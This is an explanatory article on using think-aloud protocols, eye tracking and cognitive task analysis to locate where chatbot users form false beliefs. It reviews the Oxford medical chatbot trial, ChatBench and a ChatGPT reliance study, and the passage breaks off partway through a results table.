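# Using think-aloud, eye tracking and cognitive task analysis to find where language models mislead users

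## What benchmarks leave out and what process tracing records

Process tracing means recording what a person says, looks at or does during a task in order to infer how they reached a judgement. Its methods include thinking aloud, eye tracking and cognitive task analysis, which is a family of interview and observation techniques. Psychologists developed these methods to study problem solving, reading and expert decisions. Researchers now also apply them to people who use chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT. They use them to find the point of misunderstanding, which is the earliest step in a session at which the user holds a false belief that the model's output caused or strengthened.

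A user can reject a model's wrong answer or form a false belief from a correct one. Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot for the energy content of coke made from bituminous coal. The correct figure is 24.8 million Btu (British thermal units, a measure of heat) per short ton. If the chatbot replies 28.0, an engineer with a reference table at hand may reject the number. If it replies 24.8, she may assume the figure is per metric ton, which is heavier, and make an estimate that is about 9% too low. Or the reply as a whole may be right, but she may miss a sentence four paragraphs down that limits the figure to one kind of coal. None of these cases is overreliance, the usual term for accepting a model's answer when it is wrong.

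### A benchmark without users

Most tests of language models are model-only benchmarks, which score a model's answers with no user involved. The coke question is a sample from one of them, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields that include health, law and software engineering. The model gets no search tool or background text. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A second model grades each reply. For the coke question, "24.8" counts as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect, while a reply that the model is not certain counts as no attempt.

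From these grades the test derives a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions that the model failed to get right, and it varies widely between models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

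These percentages are accurate, but readers can easily mistake them for plain error rates. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59%, yet it had the second-highest accuracy of any model on the same test. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate applies only to the remaining 42%, which works out to about five wrong answers per hundred questions.

The measure is useful for choosing a model, since a model that guesses less gives its users fewer wrong answers to accept. But it doesn't measure how many people believe those answers. A reply of 28.0 counts as one error however many engineers would spot it, and a reply of 24.8 isn't counted as an error even if half of its readers would apply it to the wrong unit. A falling error rate also doesn't guarantee that fewer people are misled, because users who see errors less often may check less.

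### The case for evaluation with users

Researchers who argue for evaluation with users point out that most safety tests cover one prompt and one reply, while people use chatbots over many turns and often over many days. A slight bias may matter little in one reply but can change whom a manager interviews if it is repeated through a month of hiring decisions. Standard tests also reflect one kind of user, because researchers or paid crowdworkers write the prompts. A nurse and a frightened patient will ask about the same symptom in different words and interpret the same reply differently.

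Their deeper objection is that such a test doesn't measure a text's effect on readers. A grader can tell whether a text contains a factual error or a slur by reading it, but can't tell that way whether it misleads anyone. Labeling a reply "manipulative" doesn't show whether it changed anyone's decision. Evaluating that effect requires measuring people's beliefs, their choices and what they do afterwards, as an Oxford trial of medical chatbots did with members of the public.

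Studies with people are slow and expensive, and deliberately exposing participants to misleading answers raises ethical problems that benchmarks don't. However, these studies can lead to cheaper tests. Once an experiment has linked a pattern in a model's output to an effect on readers, testers can search for that pattern automatically. Some researchers also replace participants with simulated users, which avoids exposing people to misleading answers, though how well a simulated user's "beliefs" match a real reader's depends on the quality of the simulation.

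Records of real conversations are another cheap alternative, and they capture how people behave outside a laboratory, but they contain only what the user typed. An engineer who reads the figure of 28.0 and then closes the window leaves the same log whether or not they believed it. A controlled experiment can show that people who used a chatbot ended with more false beliefs than people who did not, but it doesn't show how they formed those beliefs unless the researcher also records the steps in between.

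### Three kinds of record

In a concurrent think-aloud session, the participant says her thoughts while doing the task but isn't asked to explain them. The session produces a sound recording and a transcript, which psychologists call a protocol. People seldom speak in tidy sentences while they work. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) give sample fragments from someone multiplying 24 by 36 mentally: "carry the 2," "fourteen," "one forty four," "let's see" and "seven twenty." A listener can work out the method from these fragments (6 times 24 is 144, and 30 times 24 is 720), although much of the work went unspoken. Ericsson and Simon recommend warm-up exercises of this kind because people, especially students, expect to explain themselves to a listener and need practice in not doing so. In a retrospective report, the participant describes her thoughts after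 the task, sometimes with a replay to help her remember.

An eye tracker repeatedly samples where on the screen a participant is looking, and software groups the samples into fixations, the short periods when the eye rests on one spot. In reading, a fixation typically lasts a fifth to a third of a second. In *Real Reading Behavior*, Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter used automatic recordings of the sequence and duration of readers' fixations to build computer models of reading. In a study of chatbot users, the researcher would draw areas of interest on the screen, perhaps one around the number and another around the sentence that limits it, and measure how much the participant looked at each. The record contains no words or judgements, but it can show that the engineer's gaze never entered the part of the page where the limiting sentence appeared. An interview could miss this, because she cannot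 describe a sentence she never saw.

Cognitive task analysis looks for the cues, goals and judgements behind a person's decisions. In one form, the critical decision method, an interviewer takes the person through a single real incident several times, asking different questions each time. The raw data are the interview transcripts, which the analyst uses to build a timeline of what the person noticed and concluded at each stage. The psychologist John Flanagan's critical incident technique is an older, related method. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) cites its use with pilots returning from combat. Interviewers asked each pilot to recall one occasion when he had felt acutely disoriented and describe what he had seen, heard or felt that brought it on.

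The interview covers only one occasion because people can answer a general question, such as "How do you decide whether to trust the chatbot?", with a theory about themselves and without remembering any actual decision. A question such as "What was on the screen when you settled on that number?" at least directs them to a memory. The memory may still be inaccurate, and an interviewer who asks weeks later has no recording of the person's thoughts to check it against.

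### What people can put into words

In 1980, many psychologists dismissed verbal reports as introspection, which could supply hunches but not evidence. Ericsson and Simon argued in a paper that year that a spoken report is data like any other, provided the researcher has a theory of how people produce it, just as weighing an object requires some theory of how the balance works.

The theory is based on a standard account of memory. Short-term memory holds what a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items at a time. Long-term memory holds far more, but forming and storing one new item takes around eight to ten seconds. People can directly say aloud what is in short-term memory, but they must first retrieve anything older from long-term memory, where it may be missing or mixed up with similar episodes. A report made during a task, or just after a short one, should therefore be better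 than a later one.

Some mental steps never enter short-term memory, so people cannot report them. These include the intermediate stages of recognising a familiar pattern, which takes between 50 and 100 milliseconds, and those of heavily practised skills. In a study of chatbot users, an engineer who compares 28.0 with a figure she remembers has both numbers in short-term memory and can say that she is comparing them. If she just reads the number and moves on, she may have nothing to say, and her silence in the transcript could mean that she accepted the figure, skimmed it or missed it.

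Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation by how much work lies between the thought and the speech:

- At Level 1, people voice content that is already in verbal form, such as a phrase they are repeating to themselves.
- At Level 2, they put other content into words, as when someone describes an image or the position of a piece in a puzzle.
- At Level 3, they select or explain. A driver who must report every traffic hazard has to keep testing what she sees against that category, and a participant who must give reasons has to look for reasons that she may never have had in mind.

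The model predicts that Level 1 changes neither the course nor the speed of thinking. Level 2 may slow people down and produce incomplete reports, but the order of their thoughts stays largely the same. Only Level 3 should change the course of thinking, because it makes people attend to things they would otherwise ignore.

One word in the instructions can change the level. A researcher who says "Tell me what you are thinking" is asking the engineer for Level 1 or 2, while one who says "Tell me why you believe that figure" is asking for Level 3. The second request may lead her to look for a reason, find none and open a reference table. It has then worked as cognitive forcing, the term for any feature of a task that makes people reason about advice before accepting it, and a researcher who wanted to observe an uncorrected error would have helped to correct it.

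Leading questions cause a related problem. Ericsson and Simon compare three ways of learning that someone pursued a particular subgoal while solving a problem. She may mention it unprompted, name it when asked whether she had any subgoals, or say yes when asked about that specific subgoal. Logically, all three statements give the same information, but the unprompted remark is the best evidence and the yes is the worst, because she could say yes without remembering anything. "Did you notice that the figure was per short ton?" has the same weakness, and it also tells her what she should have noticed.

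### What a fixation implies

Inferring mental processes from eye-tracking records requires its own assumption. Researchers usually rely on the eye-mind assumption, which the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter proposed for reading. Under this assumption, people process the word they are fixating, for as long as they fixate it. A companion assumption holds that they interpret each word immediately rather than waiting for the end of the sentence. If both are right, a long look at a word means that the word took a long time to process.

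There is good evidence for some link of this kind. In the experiment behind *Reading Disappearing Text*, each word vanished 60 milliseconds after the reader's eye landed on it, yet readers still fixated longer on rare words than on common ones. Fixation time must therefore have reflected the work of understanding the word, not just taking in its letters.

The link is imperfect, however. *Eye Movement Control During Reading* notes, citing a series of earlier experiments, that attention generally moves to the next location before the eye does, so towards the end of a fixation a reader may already be attending to the following word. Most people have also reached the bottom of a page and found that they had taken in nothing. Even a strict version of the assumption covers only processing, so an engineer who doubts the figure of 28.0 and one who is memorising it may both look at it for a long time.

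### Reactivity and veridicality

A verbal protocol, or spoken record of someone's thinking, can go wrong in two independent ways. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, call a protocol reactive if talking changes the process under study. Talking may change the result, or it may only slow the task down, which seldom matters. A protocol lacks veridicality if it leaves out thoughts the person had or includes thoughts they never had. Russo and colleagues consider invented thoughts usually more serious than omissions, because they look just like real ones in the analysis.

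An engineer may double-check a figure only because she is talking to a researcher. If she says that she is double-checking it, her report is accurate, but it describes altered behaviour and would lead the researcher to underestimate overreliance in ordinary use. An engineer who works in silence behaves as she normally would, but she may afterwards credit her decision to a warning label that she never read, which would lead a designer to keep a useless label.

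The three methods differ in how much they carry each of these risks. Concurrent think-aloud is the most prone to reactivity. Russo and colleagues found that it changed accuracy in two of the four tasks they tried, contrary to part of Ericsson and Simon's prediction. An interview about a past incident cannot change what happened, but it relies heavily on memory. Eye tracking requires no verbal report, so it avoids invented ones, though people may read more carefully when they know their gaze is being tracked.

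Reactivity is also much easier to test than veridicality. The researcher gives the same task to a group that works in silence and compares the two groups' accuracy and time. Russo and colleagues consider veridicality nearly impossible to test without a second record of the same thinking, made at the same moment. Eye movements are among the few candidates for that record, and they carry less detail than speech.

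### Locating a point of misunderstanding

To find the step at which a user went wrong, researchers need to know the truth, or they cannot tell a false belief from an unusual but correct one. In many experiments, they therefore place a mistake, called a seeded error, in the model's output and score whether users accept or detect it. This gives them control but sacrifices some realism, since invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make on their own.

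The study also needs an exact record of the output. Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, and an engineer who remembers "about 28" may have seen 28.0 or 24.8. Researchers can tell whether the model or the engineer made the error only if they have the saved text.

The third requirement is a time-stamped trace of speech, gaze or actions that the researcher can line up with that text. The trace lets the researcher identify an earliest step. If the engineer first looked at the number at 40 seconds, copied it at 55 and never scrolled to the limiting sentence, the researcher can narrow the search to those 15 seconds and one part of the page.

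The trace still does not establish what she believed, since people copy numbers that they intend to check later. So the study needs a belief probe, a question that asks what the user believes and how confident she is. The probe must be independent of the trace, because it would be circular to infer belief from a long fixation and then conclude that long fixations reveal belief. It must also come both before and after the answer, because the output may strengthen a false belief the user already held or create a new one. Probes between turns would show more precisely when the belief changed, but each one also hints to the user that something in the last reply may need checking. A comparison group probed only at the beginning and the end can show how much difference the extra probes made.

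## The Oxford trial of medical chatbots with the public

Between August and October 2024, researchers at the University of Oxford tested whether chatbots help members of the public recognise a medical problem and choose where to go for care. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers in advance, and the researchers saved every conversation, so they could compare what a model answered on its own, what it told a user and what the user finally wrote down. They didn't record speech or eye movements, so they know much less about why a correct suggestion in a conversation was often missing from the user's answer.

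### Design and scoring

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, describe an experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. They recruited the participants online, paid them £2.25 each and assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers), without knowing which model they had. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, and the researchers stopped once each group had produced 600 answers.

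Each of the ten scenarios put the participant in the role of the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Other scenarios involved gallstones, pneumonia and the common cold. Each scenario also described the patient's daily life and medical history, including some irrelevant details, so participants had to decide what mattered.

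They then answered two questions. For the first, they chose the healthcare service they needed from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance. For the second, they had to explain their choice and name every medical condition they considered relevant. They also marked their confidence on a sliding scale.

Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the researchers combined their lists. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the combined list. Participants lost nothing by adding wrong conditions, but they named only 1.33 conditions on average, so few of them can have gained much by listing extra ones.

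### Where the correct answers disappeared

The researchers tested each model without users by giving it the full text of every scenario 60 times and asking the same questions. The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Model | Model alone | Model in conversation with a user | User's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
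| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

Given the full text, GPT-4o named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversations with users, it did so about 66% of the time, a drop of 29 percentage points before users had a correct suggestion to accept or reject. Users then named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of their final answers, a further drop of at least 31 points. Users may have dropped even more of the chatbot's correct suggestions than this suggests, because some could have recognised the condition without its help, and their correct answers would partly offset those losses.

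Llama 3 performed best alone but lost about 32 points at each stage. Command R+ performed worst alone but lost only 18 points in conversation, so its users were the most likely to see a relevant condition. Yet their answers contained the fewest relevant conditions of any group.

The control group did better than all three chatbot groups. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If about a third of the chatbot users' answers were correct, that ratio means a little under half of the control group's were.

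The gap of some 60 points between the models and their users applies to naming a condition. It was smaller for choosing a service, which matters more for a patient's safety. The models alone picked the right service in only 56.3% of cases on average (64.7% for GPT-4o, 55.5% for Command R+ and 48.8% for Llama 3). Users of each model picked it in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Llama 3's users did not do significantly worse than Llama 3 itself. The models' own mistakes could therefore explain much of why users chose the wrong service.

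### What users typed and what they took from the replies

Information was lost in both directions between users and models, which the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes as a two-way communication breakdown. To examine it, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in reply to a question from the model, and the other nine never did. In one conversation about gallstones, the user did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

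Two conversations with GPT-4o about the headache show how hard it can be to tell whether the user or the model made the mistake. Both users reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the pain had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room. The other left this out, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark room.

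Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model, since the two messages were so similar. But a sudden onset is a classic warning sign of a bleed, so the second user had omitted the most useful detail. GPT-4o was still at fault, because the remaining symptoms can indicate meningitis, which it mentioned to the first user, and because it could have asked how the pain began. Andrew Bean, the lead author, told the New York Times that chatbots should ask such questions, as doctors do, because users should not have to write a perfect prompt.

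The omission was not a point of misunderstanding, because the second user did not yet hold a false belief. If they came to believe that they had a migraine, that belief formed when they read the reply. A researcher who looked only for the first false belief would correctly identify the reply but miss the omission one message earlier that caused it.

The models made other errors that had little to do with missing symptoms. In two of the 30 conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the model gave the participant part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some users noticed errors and recovered from them. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of renal colic, the pain that kidney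 stones cause, the user guided it back to a correct answer.

Even when a chatbot named a relevant condition, users had to pick it out. The chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions users put in their final answers, 38.7% were on it. Choosing at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have given about 34%, so users did less than five percentage points better than chance. They also listed fewer conditions than the chatbots named, and someone who drops suggestions almost at random will often drop the correct one.

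### What a chat log cannot settle

Suppose a chatbot names gallstones and indigestion, and the user writes down only indigestion. She may not have read the word "gallstones", perhaps because it came fourth in a long list. She may have read it without knowing what gallstones are. Or she may have understood it but thought she was too young to have them. The chat log would look the same in each case, but a designer would need to shorten the reply in the first, explain the term in the second and give better reasons in the third.

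An eye tracker could help with the first possibility, because a user who never fixates near the word probably did not read it. A fixation would not separate the other two, but concurrent think-aloud could. "Gallstones, is that the kidneys?" would suggest confusion, while "gallstones, no, I'm too young" would suggest disbelief. Researchers have also used think-aloud with people seeking health information.

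If she says nothing, the researcher needs to ask her after the final answer what gallstones are and how likely she thought they were. These questions would also identify a user who thought gallstones were likely but didn't write them down.

The trial asked participants for their reasons, and two seemed to have judged the chatbot as they would a person. One remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But a question about reasons calls for Level 3 verbalisation, so some of these answers may not describe what participants thought at the time. Participants could also see the trial's questions throughout the task. Someone at home with stomach pain does not have to list conditions, as the trial required, so the questions may have led participants to ask the chatbots for diagnoses.

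Participants were more confident when they had chosen the right service than the wrong one. The researchers measured confidence only at the end, so they cannot say how a chatbot changed anyone's beliefs. Users' opinions of the chatbots are a poor substitute for measuring that change, because GPT-4o's users were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes even though they were worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing care.

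The text in a log can also be ambiguous. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters used a checklist for doctors' communication skills to assess 12 of the trial's longest conversations. When a model failed to reply, one rater interpreted this as a technical problem and the other as "hostile" behaviour. A technical problem is plausible, because a fault during the trial had stopped models from responding and the researchers had to replace 98 participants. An error log could confirm a fault, but it would not show how the user interpreted the missing reply.

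### Exam questions and ChatBench

Bean and colleagues also checked whether an ordinary medical benchmark would have predicted their results. They took 236 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions, choosing ones that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. They then compared each model's exam score on a scenario's topic with how well people had done on that scenario using the same model. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark, and they outscored their users in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%.

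The exam scores also had almost no correlation with the users' results, so they did not even predict which topics would give people trouble. Small samples may explain some of this, since only six questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned subarachnoid haemorrhage. But exam questions also contain much of the information that a patient would otherwise have to work out and provide. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's vague or understated complaint and a case that a clinician can use. Medical benchmarks mostly start from such a case, so they skip the stage at which the Oxford participants left out symptoms.

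In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested the gap more directly by giving people actual benchmark questions. They took 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and collected 7,336 conversations in which people tried to answer them with GPT-4o or the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Participants earned ten cents for each correct answer. They could not paste the question into the chat, so they had to put it in their own words.

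The researchers also ran each question through each model 50 times without a user. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people alone, for people who went straight to the chatbot, and for the model alone when it could answer freely.

| Subject | People alone (GPT-4o group) | People with GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone | People alone (Llama group) | People with Llama | Llama alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
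| Elementary maths | 78 | 92 | 99 | 81 | 86 | 88 |
| High school maths | 41 | 70 | 85 | 45 | 62 | 64 |
| College maths | 28 | 52 | 73 | 40 | 46 | 41 |
| Conceptual physics | 55 | 84 | 97 | 46 | 67 | 62 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 79 | 72 | 79 | 72 | 49 |

In maths and physics, people using GPT-4o did much better than people alone but clearly worse than GPT-4o alone. People using Llama did not generally do worse than Llama alone, partly because they caught some of its mistakes, which were more frequent than GPT-4o's. The average gap between the two models was 25 points without users and 9 with them, so someone choosing between them on the benchmark alone would overestimate how much users gain from the stronger model.

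How much accuracy appears to drop when users are involved also depends on how the benchmark is run. When GPT-4o could reply only with a letter, it got about half of the high school maths questions right, while people using it got 70% right. Across subjects and models, letter-only scores (with worked examples in the prompt) differed from users' scores by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 10 when the models could answer freely.

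Chang and colleagues then looked at more than 300 conversations in which a user had got a question wrong with GPT-4o's help, although GPT-4o had answered the same question correctly in all 50 trials. A separate copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations. The chatbot had given the correct answer in only 36% of them, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. Users had often asked a related but different question, or left out information that a maths problem needed. Most of these failures therefore happened before the chatbot had given a correct answer, whereas in the Oxford trial at least as many happened afterwards. One likely reason is that the medical chatbots tended to suggest several conditions and leave the user to choose.

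Unlike the Oxford trial, ChatBench also had some participants answer each question alone before they opened the chat. After using the chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and abandoned 10% of their right ones. That 10% is the closest either study comes to measuring how often a chatbot misled people, although some may have changed their answers for other reasons.

Chang and colleagues had worried that answering first might change how people used the chatbot. Accuracy with the chatbot differed between the two versions by at most three points in any subject for GPT-4o and six for Llama. In this setting, answering first therefore had little visible effect on the final answers, though it may still have changed how people reached them.

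### Simulated users

Bean and colleagues also repeated their trial with GPT-4o as the patient. They gave it each scenario, told it to use everyday language and had it consult each of the three models ten times, which produced 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right service in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, both well above the figures for real users.

The simulation was also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. For each model, the researchers fitted a line that predicted real users' accuracy on a scenario from simulated users' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that the two rose together point for point. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a service and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming a condition, with wide margins of error.

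Simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, all ten chose the right service or all ten chose a wrong one. This is unsurprising, because one model played every patient from the same prompt. That model also has the whole scenario in its input whenever it writes and processes every line of the reply, while a real user may forget a symptom or skim.

Chang and colleagues found that an untrained user simulator rarely reproduced human mistakes and made too many questions look easy. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on their participants' conversations and tested it on questions it had not seen. This raised the correlation between simulated and real accuracy from 0.41 to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for those with Llama. But giving Llama the questions directly, with no simulated user, produced a correlation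 of 0.61, so the trained simulator added little for that model.

Such a simulator might help testers choose which questions to try on people. It cannot replace a belief probe, because even if it matched people's final answers perfectly, it would not show whether they had read, understood or believed what the chatbot told them.

### Criticism and newer systems

Critics have mainly questioned how realistic the Oxford trial was. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on AI at Stanford University, told the New York Times that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about an invented case. The Decoder, a technology news site, raised the same point and added that the researchers had not tested any reasoning models. It also said they had connected to the models directly, without the background instructions that a product such as ChatGPT supplies.

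Bean and colleagues accept much of this. They used invented cases to avoid putting participants at risk, and acknowledge that participants did not feel the stress of a real illness. It's hard to say which way the invented cases biased the results. A sick person can report symptoms that no script mentions and has more reason to read carefully, but may be too frightened to do so.

Bean and colleagues also claim more on their project page than their data support. They write that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. This fairly describes the results for naming a condition, but the groups did not differ significantly in choosing a service. The control group mixed searching with judgement, so the trial did not test judgement alone.

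A more serious limitation is the age of the models. OpenAI has since retired the version of GPT-4o used in the trial. A spokesperson told the New York Times that its newer models were significantly better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. More questions should reduce the accuracy lost when users leave out symptoms, but wouldn't necessarily help users choose among the suggestions. GPT-4o's users named a relevant condition at most about half as often as the chatbot did. If a new model always obtained the missing symptoms but users still passed on only half of its correct suggestions, they would name a relevant condition in about 50% of cases, roughly the same as the control group.

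Evidence on newer products only partly addresses this. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* evaluates a health service OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 960 responses to variations on 60 written cases, the system recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. This suggests that choosing the right level of care remained a problem for the model itself, but the test did not involve users.

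*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested chatbots with users. It compared a chatbot given minimal instructions with two versions of an agent that takes people through the steps of preparing for a doctor's visit. The researchers offered the study to 5,960 US adults through Google's health app. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient's circumstances, and the agents' users more often said they felt prepared. These results favour a chatbot that structures the conversation, but they don't show whether users came away with correct beliefs.

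A Chinese trial comes closer to measuring that. According to the registry record that Syfrah (2025) reproduces, researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology planned for 6,360 participants and finished collecting data in July 2025. Each participant read one of 48 cases, listed up to three possible causes and chose a level of care. They then used either a DeepSeek model or a search engine and answered again. The record gives no results, but with both sets of answers the researchers can count how many people in each group replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

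## A think-aloud study of ChatGPT answers and the experiment that tested it

The Oxford researchers saved every conversation, but their logs couldn't show why users dropped a correct suggestion or kept a wrong one. To study that question, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first had 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. From what the participants said and did, the researchers picked out three features of the replies that seemed to affect whether users accepted them: explanations, inconsistencies (statements that cannot all be true) and sources. They then ran an experiment with 308 other people to measure how much each feature changed the answers people gave.

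### Sixteen people, three questions each

The researchers held the think-aloud sessions over Zoom in June 2024. They chose participants who differed in how much they knew about language models and how often they used them. Each person got a general knowledge question, a question about health or law (such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado) and a maths problem. Participants could send ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) as many messages as they liked and open any links it gave, but could not search the web themselves. They rated their confidence in each final answer from 1 to 7.

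Participants were told to say everything that came to mind, which is an instruction for Level 1 or 2 verbalization in Ericsson and Simon's scheme. If a participant did not think aloud, the interviewer asked what they thought the correct answer was, how confident they were and what would make them more confident. The first two questions are belief probes, but the third also invites the participant to look for gaps in the evidence.

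ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of the 48 tasks and wrong in 13, and it gave no answer in the other. Participants' final answers agreed with 33 of the 34 right responses, at a mean confidence of 5.97, and with 9 of the 13 wrong ones, at a mean confidence of 6.15. People who accepted a wrong answer were therefore about as confident as people who accepted a right one.

Kim and colleagues describe the 9 in 13 result as widespread overreliance. The 95% interval for that proportion runs from roughly 42% to 87%, and is probably too narrow because it treats the 13 answers as independent, when one person may have supplied more than one of them. The sample shows that overreliance occurs but is too small to show how common it is.

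Participants then repeated the same three questions using follow-up prompts. The researchers showed them examples, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 repeated tasks, the participant gave the same answer as before. In the other three, the participant's answer changed from wrong to right, and in two of these ChatGPT had given the correct answer the second time. Confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in 8, so the follow-up prompts raised confidence more often than they changed answers. Some participants said that seeing ChatGPT repeat an answer had reassured them, although a model can also repeat a wrong answer.

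Everyone did the version with follow-up prompts second, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the prompts from the effects of a second attempt or random variation in ChatGPT's replies.

### Two sessions, step by step

One maths problem was a variation on an old chessboard puzzle. Sue puts one grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubles the amount on each following square. How many grains go on the last square? A standard Go board has 19 lines in each direction, which form 324 squares, so the last one holds 2^323 grains. Someone who counted the 361 points where players place their stones would get 2^360, and someone who assumed a chessboard's 64 squares would get 2^63.

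ChatGPT's answer was wrong because it was based on the wrong board size. (Kim and colleagues do not report that size or the number they counted as correct.) The participant, who used language models daily but had no technical knowledge of them, read the reply and judged it correct, which is the point of misunderstanding. Checking the doubling would not have exposed the error, because the error was in the board size. The participant then checked sources, found the error and submitted the correct answer. A researcher who saw only that final answer would have recorded a success and missed the earlier false belief.

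Another participant, who had technical knowledge of language models but used them only a few times a month, had to say whether Tesla's first car came out before or after Dropbox was founded. Dropbox was founded in 2007, and Tesla unveiled its Roadster in 2006 but began delivering it in 2008, so the answer depends on which year counts as the release. ChatGPT first gave 2008 and later changed it to 2006. The participant noticed the contradiction, checked individual facts with ChatGPT over three more rounds and reached the correct answer.

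The participant in this session may not have had a false belief to correct. ChatGPT's first date was wrong, but Kim and colleagues do not report that the participant ever accepted it. From the contradiction, the participant could tell only that one of the dates was wrong, not which one. If ChatGPT had repeated 2008 every time, there would have been no contradiction to prompt the participant to check.

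### From remarks to hypotheses

The first author sorted participants' remarks into themes, then refined the themes with the other authors. Several participants treated a detailed explanation as a reason to trust the answer. One said that the more ChatGPT explained, the more they could rely on it. Contradictions made participants trust the answer less. For example, ChatGPT told one user that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but also that each city had hosted twice, which was true in June 2024. Users who noticed contradictions tended to ask more questions.

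Checking sources also seemed to help. Across both parts of the study, participants reached a correct answer in 11 tasks where ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and they had checked sources in 7 of these. But in 4 other tasks, they checked sources and still accepted the wrong answer.

The researchers had partly prompted these themes. Their list of example prompts included a request for "an explanation with supporting sources", and participants received sources in 17 tasks before they saw the list and in 30 afterwards. After the first three tasks, the interviewer also asked whether participants viewed ChatGPT's responses as explanations. Remarks about explanations and sources are therefore weaker evidence than unprompted remarks would be. The interviewer did not ask about contradictions, but the list also included telling ChatGPT that it was wrong, which could provoke one.

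Nine of the 16 participants interviewed also thought that ChatGPT's replies described, at least to some extent, how it had arrived at its answers. Step-by-step solutions to maths problems and citations encouraged this impression. A few participants, most of them with technical knowledge, disagreed, arguing that ChatGPT had only learned to produce text that looks like an explanation. Other researchers have found that such text often does not match the model's actual process. The later experiment did not test for this misunderstanding.

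### An experiment with prepared replies

In August 2024, Kim and colleagues recruited 320 US adults online and excluded 12 under rules they had set in advance. They had also registered their design and analysis plan before collecting data. Each participant answered eight questions that had two possible answers, with the help of "Theta", which the researchers described as a prototype AI system. They had prepared Theta's replies with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity.

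The experiment used a 2 × 2 × 2 within-subjects design. Theta's answer was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once. The researchers randomised the order of the questions and which combination went with each question. Participants did not learn that half of Theta's answers were wrong.

The table gives the main results. Each question had only two possible answers, so participants were accurate if they agreed with a right answer or disagreed with a wrong one, and inaccurate otherwise.

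| Theta's answer | What came with it | Agreed with Theta | Accurate | Confidence (1–7) | Clicked a source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Nothing | 67.2% | 67.2% | 4.55 | – |
| Right | Explanation | 78.2% | 78.2% | 5.26 | – |
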